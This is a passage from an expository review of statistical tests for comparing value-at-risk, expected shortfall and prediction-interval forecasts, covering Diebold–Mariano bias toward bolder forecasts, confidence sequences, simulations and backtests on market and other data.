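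Henzi and Ziegel (2022) test the strong hypothesis that one forecaster is no better than the other on any occasion. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, object that rejecting this hypothesis proves little, because a forecaster who is slightly better on Sundays but much worse on every other day would eventually cause a rejection. They instead test whether a forecaster is better on average, and construct a confidence sequence, which is a band around the observed average loss difference that contains the true average at all dates simultaneously with a probability of, say, 95 percent. If the whole band lies above zero, the candidate has been better on average so far.

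The band doesn't require independent data or unchanging conditions, but it does require a fixed limit on the loss differences. No such limit exists in advance for quantile forecasts of share returns, because the distance between the forecasts can grow. *Sequential model confidence sets* (Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a limit that depends on each day's forecasts. For tests of the average, it divides each loss difference by that day's limit. This also prevents a few crisis days from dominating, but it changes what is tested, because a day when the forecasts are far apart then counts no more than a day when they nearly agree.

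Arnold and colleagues extend the comparison to many models. Their procedure keeps a set of models that, with a chosen probability, contains the best ones at every date. "Best" can mean the lowest expected loss on every occasion, the lowest average expected loss up to every date, or the lowest average expected loss up to the present. There may be no best model under the first two definitions, and a model can leave the set and return later under the third.

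The guarantee makes the procedure slower to exclude forecasters. In 1,000 simulations with 49 forecasters, about eight remained in the set on average after 1,000 occasions. The ideal forecaster never dropped out, although the procedure allowed this in up to 10 percent of simulations. In an application to COVID-19 deaths, the procedure excluded three weak models much later at level 0.1 than at the median. Arnold and colleagues suggest that this may be because their limit is looser in the tails. The shortage of exceedances would also delay exclusion.

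Coelho's own confidence sequence uses the data more efficiently. It measures each loss difference from its quiet-day value and estimates the variance only from exceedances. A method that uses only the range of possible differences would need at least 58,000 days, or more than 230 years, before its margin of error fell below the expected difference between −2.0 and −2.326. It needs so many because the range is proportional to H, while the standard deviation is proportional only to √tau × H.

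In Coelho's simulations with normal outcomes, his sequence needed 1.6 to 2.6 times as many observations as a test with a fixed sample size and a known variance. It needed two to three times as many as the Diebold–Mariano test for the same power. If the first ratio applied to the example, 13 years would become 21 to 34. The lower bound also applies to anytime-valid procedures, so no refinement can remove the need for exceedances. The band describes only the period already scored and doesn't guarantee that the candidate will stay better.

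### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall, the average return on the days beyond the value-at-risk, has no consistent score of its own. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, explain that a score can be consistent for the two together, and give a family of such scores. Coelho uses a member of this family. For a value-at-risk forecast v and an expected shortfall forecast e, both negative returns, it is

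score = max(v − y, 0) / (tau × |e|) + v/e + log|e| − 1

If v is the true quantile, the average of max(v − y, 0) is tau × (v − ES), where ES is the true expected shortfall. Substituting this into the expected score cancels v and leaves ES/e + log|e| − 1, which is lowest when e equals ES.

As with quantiles, the difference between two such scores is known in advance unless the return falls below at least one value-at-risk forecast. But here the difference is unbounded in one direction. Suppose that daily returns are normal with a standard deviation of 1 percent and that two forecasters both correctly put the 2.5 percent value-at-risk at −1.96. The first forecasts the correct expected shortfall of −2.34, and the second a more conservative −2.80. Each percentage point the return falls below −1.96 adds 17.1 to the first forecaster's score and 14.3 to the second's, so the difference shifts by 2.8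 per point.

Coelho uses this asymmetry to show that a bolder expected shortfall forecast was worse, without assuming anything about the returns. Before scoring, the tester replaces any extreme return with a milder one, such as twice the more conservative forecast. This can only shrink the bolder forecaster's disadvantage, so a bolder forecast that still looks worse must have been worse. The conclusion covers only the days when that forecaster was the bolder one.

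Showing that the bolder forecast is better requires an assumption about the largest losses. In the example, the bolder forecast is exactly right and has the better expected score, by 0.015. If the asset also had a one in 18,000 chance each day of losing all its value, the two forecasts would be about equally good, yet 250 days of data would look the same as before in almost 99 percent of cases. If the possible loss were larger, an even smaller probability would make the forecasts equally good. Coelho proves that if a test limits its errors to δ for every distribution with a finite mean, its probability of declaring the bolder forecast better is at most δ, however much better that forecast is. This result doesn't apply to quantile forecasts, because a single loss can increase the bolder forecast's penalty by at most (1 − tau) × H more than its rival's.

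This matters for bank regulation, where a bolder forecast usually means a lower capital requirement. Fissler and colleagues suggest that a bank should have to show that its internal model beats a standard one, rather than the regulator having to show that it is worse. A bank whose expected shortfall forecasts are bolder than the standard model's can't do this without an assumption about the loss tail. It may still pass the Diebold–Mariano test on a record with few exceedances, because on quiet days the joint score also favours the forecaster who is bolder on both measures. Coelho therefore recommends that regulators who want to reward bolder expected shortfall forecasts state the limit on losses that they assume.

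## Simulations in which the better model is known

Coelho's bound on how often the Diebold–Mariano test favours the bolder forecast covers only records without a single exceedance. Most real records contain a few, and simulation can show how often the test goes wrong on those. The researcher chooses the process that generates the outcomes, and therefore knows the true quantile and which of two forecasters is better. She then generates thousands of artificial records, runs the test on each and counts the wrong verdicts. Nobody can do this with market data, because the true ranking is unknown.

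The size of a test is how often it finds a significant difference between two equally good forecasters. For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, this should happen in 5 percent of records, with half of those results favouring each forecaster. Power is how often the test finds the better forecaster significantly better. A wrong-direction error, or type III error, is a significant result in favour of the worse forecaster. Counting every significant result as power hides these errors, since a test could reject in 10 percent of records and favour the worse forecaster in nearly all of those.

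### Fat-tailed returns and a normal forecast

Bauer (2025), in *Evaluating Financial Tail Risk Forecasts*, simulated daily returns from a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which produces extreme days more often than a normal distribution does. One forecaster knows this distribution, and the other assumes a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 1 percent, the true 1 percent quantile is −2.65 percent and the normal forecast is −2.33 percent. On a portfolio of 1 million dollars, the first forecaster reports a value-at-risk of 26,147 dollars and the second reports 22,995 dollars.

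Bauer ran 50,000 simulations and applied the two-sided Diebold–Mariano test at the 5 percent level to windows of one to ten years.

| Quantile level | Significant result for | 251 days | 500 days | 1,000 days | 2,500 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | True model | 0.9% | 2.3% | 5.4% | 15.2% |
| 0.01 | Normal model | 3.8% | 3.8% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | True model | 11.3% | 11.8% | 14.7% | 25.7% |
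| 0.05 | Normal model | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | True model | 18.2% | 26.0% | 41.5% | 76.8% |
| 0.1 | Normal model | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At level 0.01, the test rarely gives a significant result after one year, and about four out of five of those results favor the wrong model. That share falls to about one in five after four years and one in fifty after ten. Even after ten years, the test detects the better model in only 15 percent of records.

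The power is so low partly because the normal forecast is not very wrong at this level. Returns fall below the forecast on 1.5 percent of days instead of 1 percent, and its expected score is only about 2 percent worse than the true model's. By the sample-size formula used earlier, an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference would require about 16,000 days, or roughly 64 years.

The results look much better at levels 0.05 and 0.1, partly because there are more exceedances and partly because the test is biased toward the bolder forecast, which at these levels is the true model. The normal forecast is bolder than the true model at level 0.01 but more conservative at the other two. It is −1.64 against a true quantile of −1.51 at level 0.05, and −1.28 against −1.08 at level 0.1. The near absence of wrong-direction errors at these two levels therefore does not show that the test is safe against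 a forecaster who is too bold. In another of Bauer's simulations at level 0.1, a 251-day test detected a forecaster who was too conservative, reporting the 9 percent quantile, in 7.4 percent of records, but detected one who was too bold, reporting the 11 percent quantile, in only 2.9 percent.

Bauer also compared the two models on value-at-risk and expected shortfall together. A joint score for the two measures, which also depends on how far returns fall beyond the threshold, raised the test's power from 15 to 36 percent at level 0.01 and 2,500 days. But the joint score did not help with short records. After 251 days, the test favoured the true model in 0.5 percent of records and the normal model in 8.6 percent.

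### A bank that reports the wrong quantile

A bank might know the true distribution and still understate its risk so that it can hold less capital. Bauer simulated a forecaster who reports the 2.5 percent quantile as the 1 percent quantile. In the example above, this means reporting −1.96 instead of −2.65, which understates the risk by about a quarter. The Diebold–Mariano test comparing this forecast with the true one detected the understatement in 5 percent of one-year records, 16 percent of two-year records, 37 percent of four-year records and 81 percent of ten-year records.

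Counting exceedances again detects a wrong threshold much faster than comparing scores. Over 250 independent days, a threshold that returns cross 2.5 percent of the time has a 75 percent chance of five or more exceedances, compared with 11 percent for a correct threshold. But the count is not reliable by itself. Argyropoulos and Panopoulou (2019), in *Backtesting VaR and ES under the magnifying glass*, simulated many tests of a single forecaster's exceedances. With one year of data, the tests tended to reject correct forecasts too often and had low power against wrong ones. Argyropoulos and Panopoulou recommend using two years.

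In short records, the test detects too much caution more often than too little. After 251 days, the detection rate was 14 percent for a forecaster who reported the 0.5 percent quantile and 2.5 percent for one who reported the 2 percent quantile, although the two forecasts are about equally far from the truth. After 2,500 days, the rates were 45 and 52 percent. In a short record, the test catches the cautious forecaster mostly because it favours whichever forecast is less cautious, and here that forecast is the right one.

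### Changing volatility

Real markets alternate between calm and turbulent periods, so for a more realistic test Bauer used a version of the GARCH model in which a fall in prices raises the next day's volatility more than an equal rise does. Both forecasters knew each day's volatility, but only one knew that the shocks had fat tails, while the other assumed they were normal. Bauer ran 10,000 simulations at level 0.01. With one year of data, the test favoured the true model in 0.5 percent of simulations and the normal model in 10.1 percent. With ten years, it favoured the true model in 8.6 percent and the normal model in 0.8 percent.

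Volatility makes the problem worse because it multiplies the loss differences, so the average depends heavily on whether the few exceedances happened to fall on turbulent days. Bauer also found that short records that rank the models wrongly often underestimate the variance of the average. The standard error is then too small, which makes the wrong ranking look significant.

Bauer reports almost the same error rates for a rival with the right shock distribution but the wrong volatility equation. This is surprising, because such a rival's forecasts should be too bold on some days and too conservative on others, which would not produce the same one-sided bias. The result for the normal rival fits the theory better and deserves more weight.

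### The model confidence set

Researchers often compare many models at once. The model confidence set, which Peter Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason introduced in 2011, is a group of models that should contain the best candidate with a chosen probability. To build it, researchers first test whether all the candidates have equal expected loss. If the test rejects equality, they remove the model whose loss is furthest above the average, measured in standard errors, and test the rest again. The models left when the test no longer rejects equality form the confidence set.

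The set is a bit like a confidence interval. If the data contain little information, it should be large, which doesn't mean that all its members are equally good. Unlike the sequential version by Arnold and colleagues, it is valid only for one fixed window.

Bauer gave the procedure five models. One was the true model, three omitted fat tails, the asymmetric response of volatility, or both, and the fifth assumed constant volatility. He set the confidence level at 75 percent because the procedure removes very few models at higher levels. The table shows how often the procedure removed each model at quantile level 0.01 in the simulated market with the fattest tails.

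| Model | 63 days | 251 days | 1,000 days | 2,500 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True model | 49% | 22% | 9% | 4% |
| Fat tails, wrong volatility response | 49% | 22% | 15% | 15% |
| Normal tails, right volatility response | 8% | 2% | 5% | 11% |
| Normal tails, wrong volatility response | 26% | 9% | 9% | 21% |
| Constant volatility | 67% | 59% | 86% | 99% |

With a quarter of a year of data (63 days), the procedure removed the true model in almost half of the simulations, although it should have kept it in at least 75 percent. With one year (251 days), it kept the true model in 78 percent, which meets that requirement, but it still removed the true model about ten times as often as the otherwise identical model with normal tails. Every model was removed less often with one year of data than with a quarter. If the procedure were using the extra data well, it would have removed bad models more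 often, so many of the removals at 63 days were probably errors.

The procedure did find the constant-volatility model, which has by far the largest expected loss. After ten years of data at level 0.01, about three and a half of the five models remained on average. At level 0.1, about one and a half remained, and the procedure had removed both models with normal tails in at least 98 percent of simulations. Bauer concludes that the procedure can remove the worst models after about a year, but is not suitable for finding models that are too optimistic at level 0.01.

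Increasing the number of candidates to ten made the procedure remove the constant-volatility model somewhat less often, because it requires stronger evidence for each further removal. Some researchers use the confidence set, computed over windows of only a few months, to choose which models to average. Bauer advises against this because the average could easily exclude the best model.

### Two equally good forecasters

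One forecaster is always better in Bauer's comparisons, so his results don't separate bias from low power. Coelho isolates the bias by making both forecasters equally good. Both forecasters issue 99 percent prediction intervals. The first interval is 15 percent narrower than the correct one, and the second is just wide enough to have the same expected interval score. For a standard normal outcome, the correct interval is ±2.58 and the two forecasts are ±2.19 and about ±3.15.

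Coelho ran 1,000 simulations with normal outcomes and 1,000 with fat-tailed outcomes. The volatility of the fat-tailed outcomes changes, but both forecasters know it. A miss is an outcome outside the interval. A test at the 5 percent level should favour each forecaster in 2.5 percent of records if the two are equally good.

| Outcomes | Rounds | Expected misses of the narrower interval | Test favours narrower | Test favours wider | Bootstrap-t favours narrower |
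|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 250 | 7 | 12.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Normal | 1,000 | 29 | 4.3% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Normal | 4,000 | 115 | 3.5% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| Fat-tailed | 250 | 4 | 18.6% | 0.0% | 6.4% |
| Fat-tailed | 1,000 | 16 | 8.9% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Fat-tailed | 4,000 | 63 | 5.2% | 1.0% | 2.9% |

In the normal case with 250 rounds, fewer than one record in a thousand has no misses, so the theorem about records without misses explains almost none of the 12 percent error rate. Most of the errors come from records with a few misses, not enough to offset the narrower interval's small gains in the other rounds.

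Coelho repeated the exercise with intervals from 80 to 99 percent. The error rate depended mainly on the expected number of misses, whatever the level and the number of rounds. With fewer than 25 expected misses, the test favoured the narrower interval more than 5 percent of the time, twice the nominal rate. With fat tails, this also happened with 31, 35 and 63 expected misses. If the same limit holds for a single quantile, a correct 1 percent forecast needs about 2,500 trading days, or ten years, to reach 25 expected exceedances. A 5 percent forecast of quarterly growth needs 500 quarters.

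The Diebold–Mariano test works well once there are enough misses. In a second design, one forecaster issued the correct interval and the other a wrong one, and the records were long enough for a test with a known variance to have 80 percent power. The Diebold–Mariano test had 74 to 84 percent power and never favoured the worse forecaster in 200 simulations per case. Results from this design also support the claim that misses are the effective sample size. Coelho's confidence sequence needed a median of between 126 and 237 misses to identify the worse forecaster. This number hardly changed between 80 percent and 99.5 percent intervals, although the wider intervals required far more rounds.

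An approximate confidence sequence, which also relies on the average becoming normally distributed, did much worse under repeated checking. With two equally good forecasters and 99 percent intervals, it wrongly declared a difference at some point in 58 to 60 percent of the normal records and 72 to 75 percent of the fat-tailed ones. Coelho's own sequence did so in at most 0.1 percent of records.

### Why the standard corrections fail

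The Diebold–Mariano test rejects too often in small samples, and economists have several corrections for this. The best known, by David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold, shrinks the statistic and replaces the normal critical value with one from a Student t distribution. For one-step forecasts and 250 rounds, it shrinks the statistic by 0.2 percent and raises the critical value from 1.96 to 1.97. In the normal case, this lowered Coelho's error rate only from 12.0 to 11.9 percent.

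Fixed-smoothing methods raise the critical value to allow for noise in the estimated long-run variance. The version that Coelho tested estimates this variance from the slowest fluctuations in the series of loss differences. With 250 rounds, it uses a critical value of about 2.18. It lowered the error rate to 10.8 percent in the normal case and from 18.6 to 17.4 percent in the fat-tailed one.

These methods work on the problem they were designed for. In *ForeComp*, Shin and Schor (2026) simulated forecasts scored by squared error, where neighbouring loss differences are strongly correlated. With 75 forecasts made 12 periods ahead, the original test rejected a true hypothesis of equal accuracy in 16.0 percent of simulations on average, against a nominal 5 percent. The Harvey correction reduced this to 10.8 percent, and a fixed-smoothing test to 5.2 percent. The excess rejections in these simulations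 came mainly from a poor estimate of the variance.

In a tail comparison, the main problem is skewness, because the bolder forecast has many small gains and a few large losses. Widening both critical values slightly cannot fix an error that occurs almost entirely on one side.

A bootstrap-t test estimates a separate critical value for each side from the record itself. The tester draws rounds at random from the record, with replacement, to form a new sample of the same length. The tester then calculates the Diebold–Mariano statistic for the new sample, using the difference between its average and the original record's average. Coelho repeated this 499 times per record and used the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results instead of ±1.96. Some resamples contain unusually few exceedances, and their statistics strongly favour the bolder forecast. This moves the critical value on that side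 outward, so the bolder forecast needs stronger evidence to be judged better.

The bootstrap-t test wrongly favoured the narrower interval at most 3.6 percent of the time in every case except the one with four expected misses, where the rate was 6.4 percent. It lost little power. In the second design, it detected the worse forecaster in 68 to 88 percent of records, about as often as the ordinary test did. When loss differences depend on each other over time, the bootstrap has to resample blocks of consecutive rounds instead of single rounds.

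The bootstrap has no guarantee in short samples, and resampling can't create exceedances that the record lacks. Bauer warns against relying on bootstrapped critical values when the level is 0.025 or lower and the record covers two years or less. His model confidence set, which also uses resampling, removed the true model too often in short records at level 0.01. Bootstrap-t is the best of the simple corrections that Coelho tried, but one year of data is still not enough.

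### Subsampling when the variance is infinite

Frederiksen and colleagues tested their results for infinite variance by simulating the loss differences without any forecasts. Each difference was half the previous one plus a new random shock, and the expected difference was zero. The shocks came from stable distributions with tail indices between 1.1 and 1.9, where a lower index means heavier tails. In one set of simulations, extreme shocks were equally likely in both directions, and in the other, 90 percent of them were in the same direction.

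The Diebold–Mariano test did well with symmetric shocks. It rejected the true hypothesis in 3.0 to 7.6 percent of 10,000 simulations per case, close to the nominal 5 percent. The rejection rates for the skewed shocks were much higher:

| Tail index | Diebold–Mariano, 1,000 observations | Diebold–Mariano, 100,000 observations | Subsampling, 1,000 observations | Subsampling, 100,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
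| 1.1 | 71.2% | 70.6% | 50.4% | 15.1% |
| 1.3 | 35.2% | 33.0% | 15.3% | 6.0% |
| 1.5 | 18.0% | 16.3% | 8.3% | 4.9% |
| 1.9 | 8.0% | 6.0% | 4.6% | 4.0% |

The cause resembles the problem with rare exceedances. If nearly all the extremes are positive and the true average is zero, the ordinary values must be negative on average. A typical record has too few of the largest extremes, so its average is below zero. This effect fades as the record grows if the variance is finite, but not if it is infinite, because then ever larger extremes matter and the record never contains enough of them.

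Subsampling, which takes its critical values from many short blocks of the record, corrects most of this error when the tail index is at least 1.5, the value in the won–dollar example. At an index of 1.1, it still rejects a true hypothesis half the time with 1,000 observations and 15 percent of the time with 100,000. Subsampling is guaranteed to be accurate only as the length of the record approaches infinity, and in the worst cases no real record is long enough to come close to that limit.

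When the variance was finite, subsampling had about as much power as the ordinary test, so using it as a check loses little power. But these simulations contain no thresholds or exceedances, so they don't show how well subsampling works for a 1 percent quantile in a short record.

### What fixed models and stable conditions leave out

The forecasters that Bauer and Coelho simulated do not estimate anything from the data. Bauer fixed the parameters of all his models to separate the behaviour of the tests from the quality of the estimates. Frederiksen and colleagues also set estimation error aside. In practice, a risk model uses uncertain parameters estimated from a limited number of past returns.

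Estimation can change which model is better. The correct model may have more parameters than a simple rival, and with little data, errors in estimating them can hurt its forecasts more than wrong assumptions hurt the rival's. Bauer notes that models can rank differently by expected loss when their parameters are estimated than when they have the ideal values that unlimited data would give. Matsuda and Sato (2026), in *Fitting Dynamic Conditional Densities to Cross-Sectional Returns with Persistent Tail Intensities*, re-estimate every stage of their model of share returns in each simulated sample. Re-estimating several models over thousands of long records takes a great deal of computing, which Bauer gives as a further reason for not doing so.

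The rules that govern volatility in the simulated markets also stay the same for all 2,500 days, though volatility itself may rise and fall. Over ten real years, regulations, trading methods and the economy all change, and a model that was better at the start may be worse at the end. Bauer's results suggest that a comparison at level 0.01 needs a window of several years, and he points out that a longer window is more likely to contain such a change.

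The error rates are also specific to the pairs of forecasts compared. Bauer's 3.8 percent applies to a normal model in a market with four degrees of freedom, and Coelho's 12 percent to an interval that is 15 percent too narrow and an equally bad rival. In Coelho's main design, each round's shock is independent of the others, so 25 expected misses means 25 separate events. In a market where the forecasters don't know the current volatility, many of those misses could come from a single crisis, and the test would need more than 25 expected misses to be reliable.

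## Tests on long records of past data

Real market records contain the crises, estimation errors and changing conditions that simulations leave out, but nobody knows which model is truly better. A long record partly makes up for this. Twenty years of daily returns contain about 5,000 observations, or twenty windows of 250 days. A researcher can compare two models using one window alone, then check the result against the other 4,750 days. At the 2.5 percent level, a correct forecast has about 6 expected exceedances in the window and about 119 outside it, so the ranking on the other days is much more reliable. Repeating this for every window shows how often the ranking from a short test differs from the ranking on the rest of the record.

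### The 250-day window in bank regulation

Researchers study 250-day windows because bank supervisors use them. Under the Basel Committee's rules, the daily check of a bank's 99 percent value-at-risk covers the past 250 trading days. The bank counts exceptions twice, once with its actual results and once with the results it would have had if its positions had not changed since the previous evening. The larger count applies, and a day with missing data counts as an exception.

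A bank with up to four exceptions is in the green zone, and its capital requirement has a multiplier of 1.50. A fifth exception moves the bank into the amber zone and raises the multiplier to 1.70. The multiplier then climbs in steps to 2.00 at ten exceptions, where the red zone begins and the supervisor may forbid the bank from using its model.

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains the size of these steps. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the bank's threshold is really a 2 percent quantile. In a normal distribution, the 2 percent quantile lies 2.05 standard deviations from the mean and the 1 percent quantile lies 2.33, so the threshold should be about 13 percent further out. The multiplier therefore rises by about 13 percent, from 1.50 to 1.70.

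The Committee uses three zones because no single cut-off keeps both kinds of error small. According to its table of probabilities, a bank whose losses exceed the threshold three times as often as they should reaches the red zone in only 22 percent of years. The limits for individual trading desks are even looser. A desk must stop using the internal model after more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99 percent level, or more than 30 at the 97.5 percent level, and both limits are 4.8 times the expected number. A desk whose 99 percent threshold is really a 95 percent threshold stays within the 12-exception limit in 52 percent of years.

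The capital requirement depends on expected shortfall at the 97.5 percent level, which the Basel Committee requires banks to calculate every day. A count of exceptions does not measure how far losses exceed the threshold, so a bank with a correct value-at-risk could understate its expected shortfall and remain in the green zone.

### The case for comparative backtests

Nolde and Ziegel (2017), in *Elicitability and Backtesting*, call this kind of check a traditional backtest. It starts by assuming that the bank's model is correct, and the bank passes unless the data contradict that assumption. Nolde and Ziegel object that many wrong models pass, so a bank has an incentive to choose whichever passing model gives the lowest capital requirement.

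Nolde and Ziegel simulated ten forecasters over 5,000 days of returns with changing volatility and skewed, fat-tailed shocks. One forecaster knew the process, and the others estimated their models from the previous 500 days. At the 1 percent level, a test of the exceedance rate rejected only two of the ten. Four of the eight that passed had assumed the wrong distribution of shocks when they estimated volatility. In a comparison of quantile scores, the forecaster who knew the process did significantly better than each of the other nine.

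They therefore support the proposal by Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting that a bank's model should have to beat the regulator's standard model in a comparative backtest. With a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, the bank is in the green zone if the Diebold–Mariano statistic is above 1.64 and in the red zone if it is below −1.64. Anything in between is yellow and needs further investigation. A bank with too little data for a conclusive result is usually green under the Basel rules but yellow under this test.

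Nolde and Ziegel recommend that the Committee keep a traditional test as a first stage and apply the comparative test to banks that pass it. For the standard model, which should work reasonably well in many conditions, they suggest filtered historical simulation. This method rescales past returns to the current level of volatility and uses them as the forecast distribution.

The main objection is that a year of data contains too few exceedances for such a comparison. In Nolde and Ziegel's simulation, rankings became reasonably stable only with at least 1,000 scored days, and they warn that using 250 days can greatly distort both kinds of backtest. Bauer's simulations suggest that at the 1 percent level, most banks would be in the yellow zone after a year, and the few clear results would mostly favour the bolder model.

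Nolde and Ziegel scored six methods on 10,920 days of the NASDAQ share index, from the early 1970s to 2016. At the 1 percent level, a model that assumed normal shocks had exceedances on 2.3 percent of days. It scored significantly worse than each of the other five methods, and about 8 percent worse than the best. The other five had scores within 1 percent of one another.

### Seven share indices in 250-day windows

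Coelho tested how reliable verdicts based on one year of data are, using daily returns from January 2000 to September 2026 on seven share indices, including the S&P 500, the FTSE 100, the Nikkei 225 and Brazil's Bovespa. Six models forecast value-at-risk and expected shortfall one day ahead. Two were historical simulations, based on the last 250 and 500 returns. A third estimated volatility by giving older returns less weight, and assumed normal shocks. The other three combined GARCH volatility forecasts, which rise after large moves, with normal shocks, fat-tailed shocks or filtered historical simulation.

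After setting aside the first 1,250 days, Coelho had between 3,638 and 5,541 scored days per index. He tested all 15 pairs of six models in every 250-day window, which gave 2,130 tests at each level. Coelho calls a model bolder in a window if its expected shortfall forecast was less extreme on average. He used the joint score for value-at-risk and expected shortfall, so his results aren't direct evidence about the plain quantile score, although both scores favour bolder models on quiet days.

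The table shows results for the ordinary Diebold–Mariano test and the bootstrap-t version, which takes its critical values from resampled blocks of the record. A verdict is contradicted if the other model had the better average score over all the days outside the window.

| | Ordinary test, 2.5% level | Ordinary test, 1% level | Bootstrap-t, 2.5% level | Bootstrap-t, 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
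| Tests with a significant result | 17.8% | 18.0% | 18% | 20% |
| Significant results favouring the bolder model | 73.1% | 80.2% | 51% | 60% |
| Contradicted, among those favouring the bolder model | 18.4% | 21.1% | 12.9% | 14.2% |
| Contradicted, among those favouring the more conservative model | 6.9% | 10.5% | 9.5% | 6.3% |

The median window had nine exceedances at the 2.5 percent level and four at the 1 percent level. An exceedance here is a day on which the return fell below at least one of the two forecasts, so these counts are higher than a single correct forecast would give.

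Bolder models may really be better, so a test that prefers them is not necessarily wrong. Coelho therefore also ran the test on each index's full record. At the 2.5 percent level, 67 percent of the significant full-record results favoured the bolder model, only slightly less than the 73 percent in short windows. At the 1 percent level, the share was 51 percent on the full record and 80 percent in short windows. That 80 percent is also suspicious because the models were generally too bold already. Across the indices, returns fell below the 1 percent thresholds between 1.1 and 2.1 times as often as they should.

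If a significant result carried no information, the other days in the record would contradict it about half the time. Even when the result favored the bolder model, they contradicted it in only about one case in five. But a supervisor who lowered a bank's capital requirement after each such result would still be acting against the rest of the record that often.

The 2,130 tests are far from independent, because the 15 pairs for an index share the same returns and a crisis hits several indices at once. Coelho allowed for this by resampling whole calendar years, keeping every window whose midpoint fell in a chosen year. The evidence that verdicts for bolder models are less reliable is reasonably clear at the 2.5 percent level, where the 95 percent interval for the gap between the two contradiction rates is 1.7 to 19.7 percentage points. It is borderline at the 1 percent level, where the interval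 is 0.0 to 18.9 points. The interval for the share of verdicts favouring the bolder model is 54 to 89 percent at the 2.5 percent level, which includes the full-record figure of 67 percent. At the 1 percent level it is 67 to 90 percent, well above the full-record figure of 51 percent.

The bootstrap-t test removed most of the tendency to favour bolder models without giving fewer significant results. The share of verdicts in either direction that were contradicted fell from about 15 to 11 percent at the 2.5 percent level and from about 19 to 11 percent at the 1 percent level. At the 1 percent level, the test's verdicts for the bolder model were still less reliable than those for the other model.

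Coelho also applied his assumption-free method for showing that a bolder expected shortfall forecast was worse. It was never conclusive within a 250-day window. Over the full records, it was conclusive for 48 percent of pairs at the 2.5 percent level, with a median of 203 exceedances per pair, and for 44 percent at the 1 percent level, with a median of 104. The ordinary test never significantly contradicted these conclusions.

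### Intervals for electricity, traffic and currencies

Coelho's second study also uses long records but tests forecasts further into the tail. Its seven public series include hourly electricity prices for Germany and Luxembourg, the share of time that vehicles occupy a stretch of road, a daily exchange rate, and the oil temperature of an electricity transformer. The scored records contain between 5,538 and 66,146 rounds.

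Six online conformal methods issued prediction intervals at four levels. Such methods adjust the width of their intervals as hits and misses accumulate, so that the intervals contain the outcome about as often as they should. The six shared one central forecast and one estimate of recent volatility, so they differed only in how they tracked the tails. Comparing the 15 pairs of methods on each of seven series gave 105 comparisons at each level, with the interval score as the loss.

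Coelho first tested each pair on the whole record. He then tested it on the first half alone and checked whether the winner also had the better average score in the second half.

| Interval | Median misses per pair | Pairs the Diebold–Mariano test told apart | Pairs Coelho's confidence sequence told apart | Significant Diebold–Mariano results in first half | Same winner in second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
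| 80% | 3,905 | 82% | 70% | 72 | 100% |
| 90% | 1,982 | 67% | 48% | 66 | 97% |
| 95% | 978 | 65% | 39% | 59 | 95% |
| 99% | 179 | 54% | 18% | 49 | 90% |

Fewer pairs of methods could be told apart at the higher levels, mainly because misses were scarce. The methods did not become more alike, since the typical score difference, relative to the distance between the two intervals, was 0.35 for 80 percent intervals and 0.50 for 99 percent intervals. A confidence sequence based only on the range of possible score differences had the largest drop, separating 44 percent of pairs at the 80 percent level and none at the 99 percent level.

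At the 99 percent level, five of the 49 first-half verdicts reversed in the second half. The median pair should have had about 90 misses in half a record, and in most of Coelho's simulations the Diebold–Mariano test became unreliable only below 25. But in real series, misses can cluster and the better method can change over time, so 90 misses may give less evidence than 90 separate events would.

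Coelho's confidence sequence reached 149 verdicts on the first half of the data across the four levels, and all of them held up in the second half. The tradeoff was fewer verdicts at the 99 percent level, where it reached only 15, while the Diebold–Mariano test reached 44 that held up and five that did not. Someone choosing a forecasting method for daily use might reasonably prefer the Diebold–Mariano test, while a regulator might prefer the confidence sequence.

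### Forecasts of the won–dollar exchange rate

Frederiksen and colleagues used the plain quantile score to compare 5 percent value-at-risk forecasts for the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the US dollar. The test covered 6,333 days from 2000 to 2025, over which a correct forecast would produce about 317 exceedances on average. Of the ten methods, three took the quantile of the last 125, 250 or 500 returns, four were GARCH models, and three were score-driven models, which adjust their forecasts each day in the direction that would have improved the latest score. The researchers estimated the models' parameters on data from the 1990s and kept them fixed for the next 26 years.

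One of the GARCH models had the lowest average loss. Its parameters were chosen to minimise a joint score for value-at-risk and expected shortfall, rather than to fit the whole distribution of returns. It was significantly better than all nine other models in Diebold–Mariano tests, with statistics between 2.5 and 5.5.

The subsampling test, which takes its critical values from short blocks of the record, confirmed only some of the nine results. The GARCH model still came out better than the three score-driven models, but the test could not reject equal accuracy with any of the three methods based on past quantiles. Against the 500-day version of these methods, the statistic was 5.23 in favour of the GARCH model. That is well above the usual threshold of 1.96, but it lies between the subsampling critical values of −2.09 and 6.29.

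Frederiksen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to heavy, skewed tails in the loss differences. About 86 percent of the most extreme 1 percent of differences favoured the GARCH model. This explanation seems incomplete, because in their simulations such a skew made the ordinary test favour the forecaster with the rare large losses too often, and here that forecaster is the 500-day method. The skew alone would therefore not make the test wrongly favour the GARCH model.

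Persistence probably contributes as well. After a crisis, the 500-day method keeps its threshold far out for up to two years, while the GARCH threshold soon moves back, so the GARCH model has a slightly lower loss on almost every quiet day. A block of the record that falls in such a period gives a large positive statistic, which would help to explain why the upper critical value is as high as 6.29.

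The subsampling result shows that 26 years of data may not be enough to tell whether the simple methods are as good as the GARCH model when a few crises cause most of the variation in the loss differences. It doesn't show that they are as good, because all three had a higher average loss and a stricter test more often misses real differences. The fixed parameters also limit the conclusion, because a bank would re-estimate its models regularly.

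### What past data cannot settle

The ranking on the days outside a window is also an estimate. Bauer compares a normal forecast with the true fat-tailed one at the 1 percent level. Over 4,500 days, a typical record length for Coelho's indices, the normal forecast would have the lower cumulative loss about 7 percent of the time, by the normal approximation. Some of the conclusions that Coelho counts as contradicted may therefore be right.

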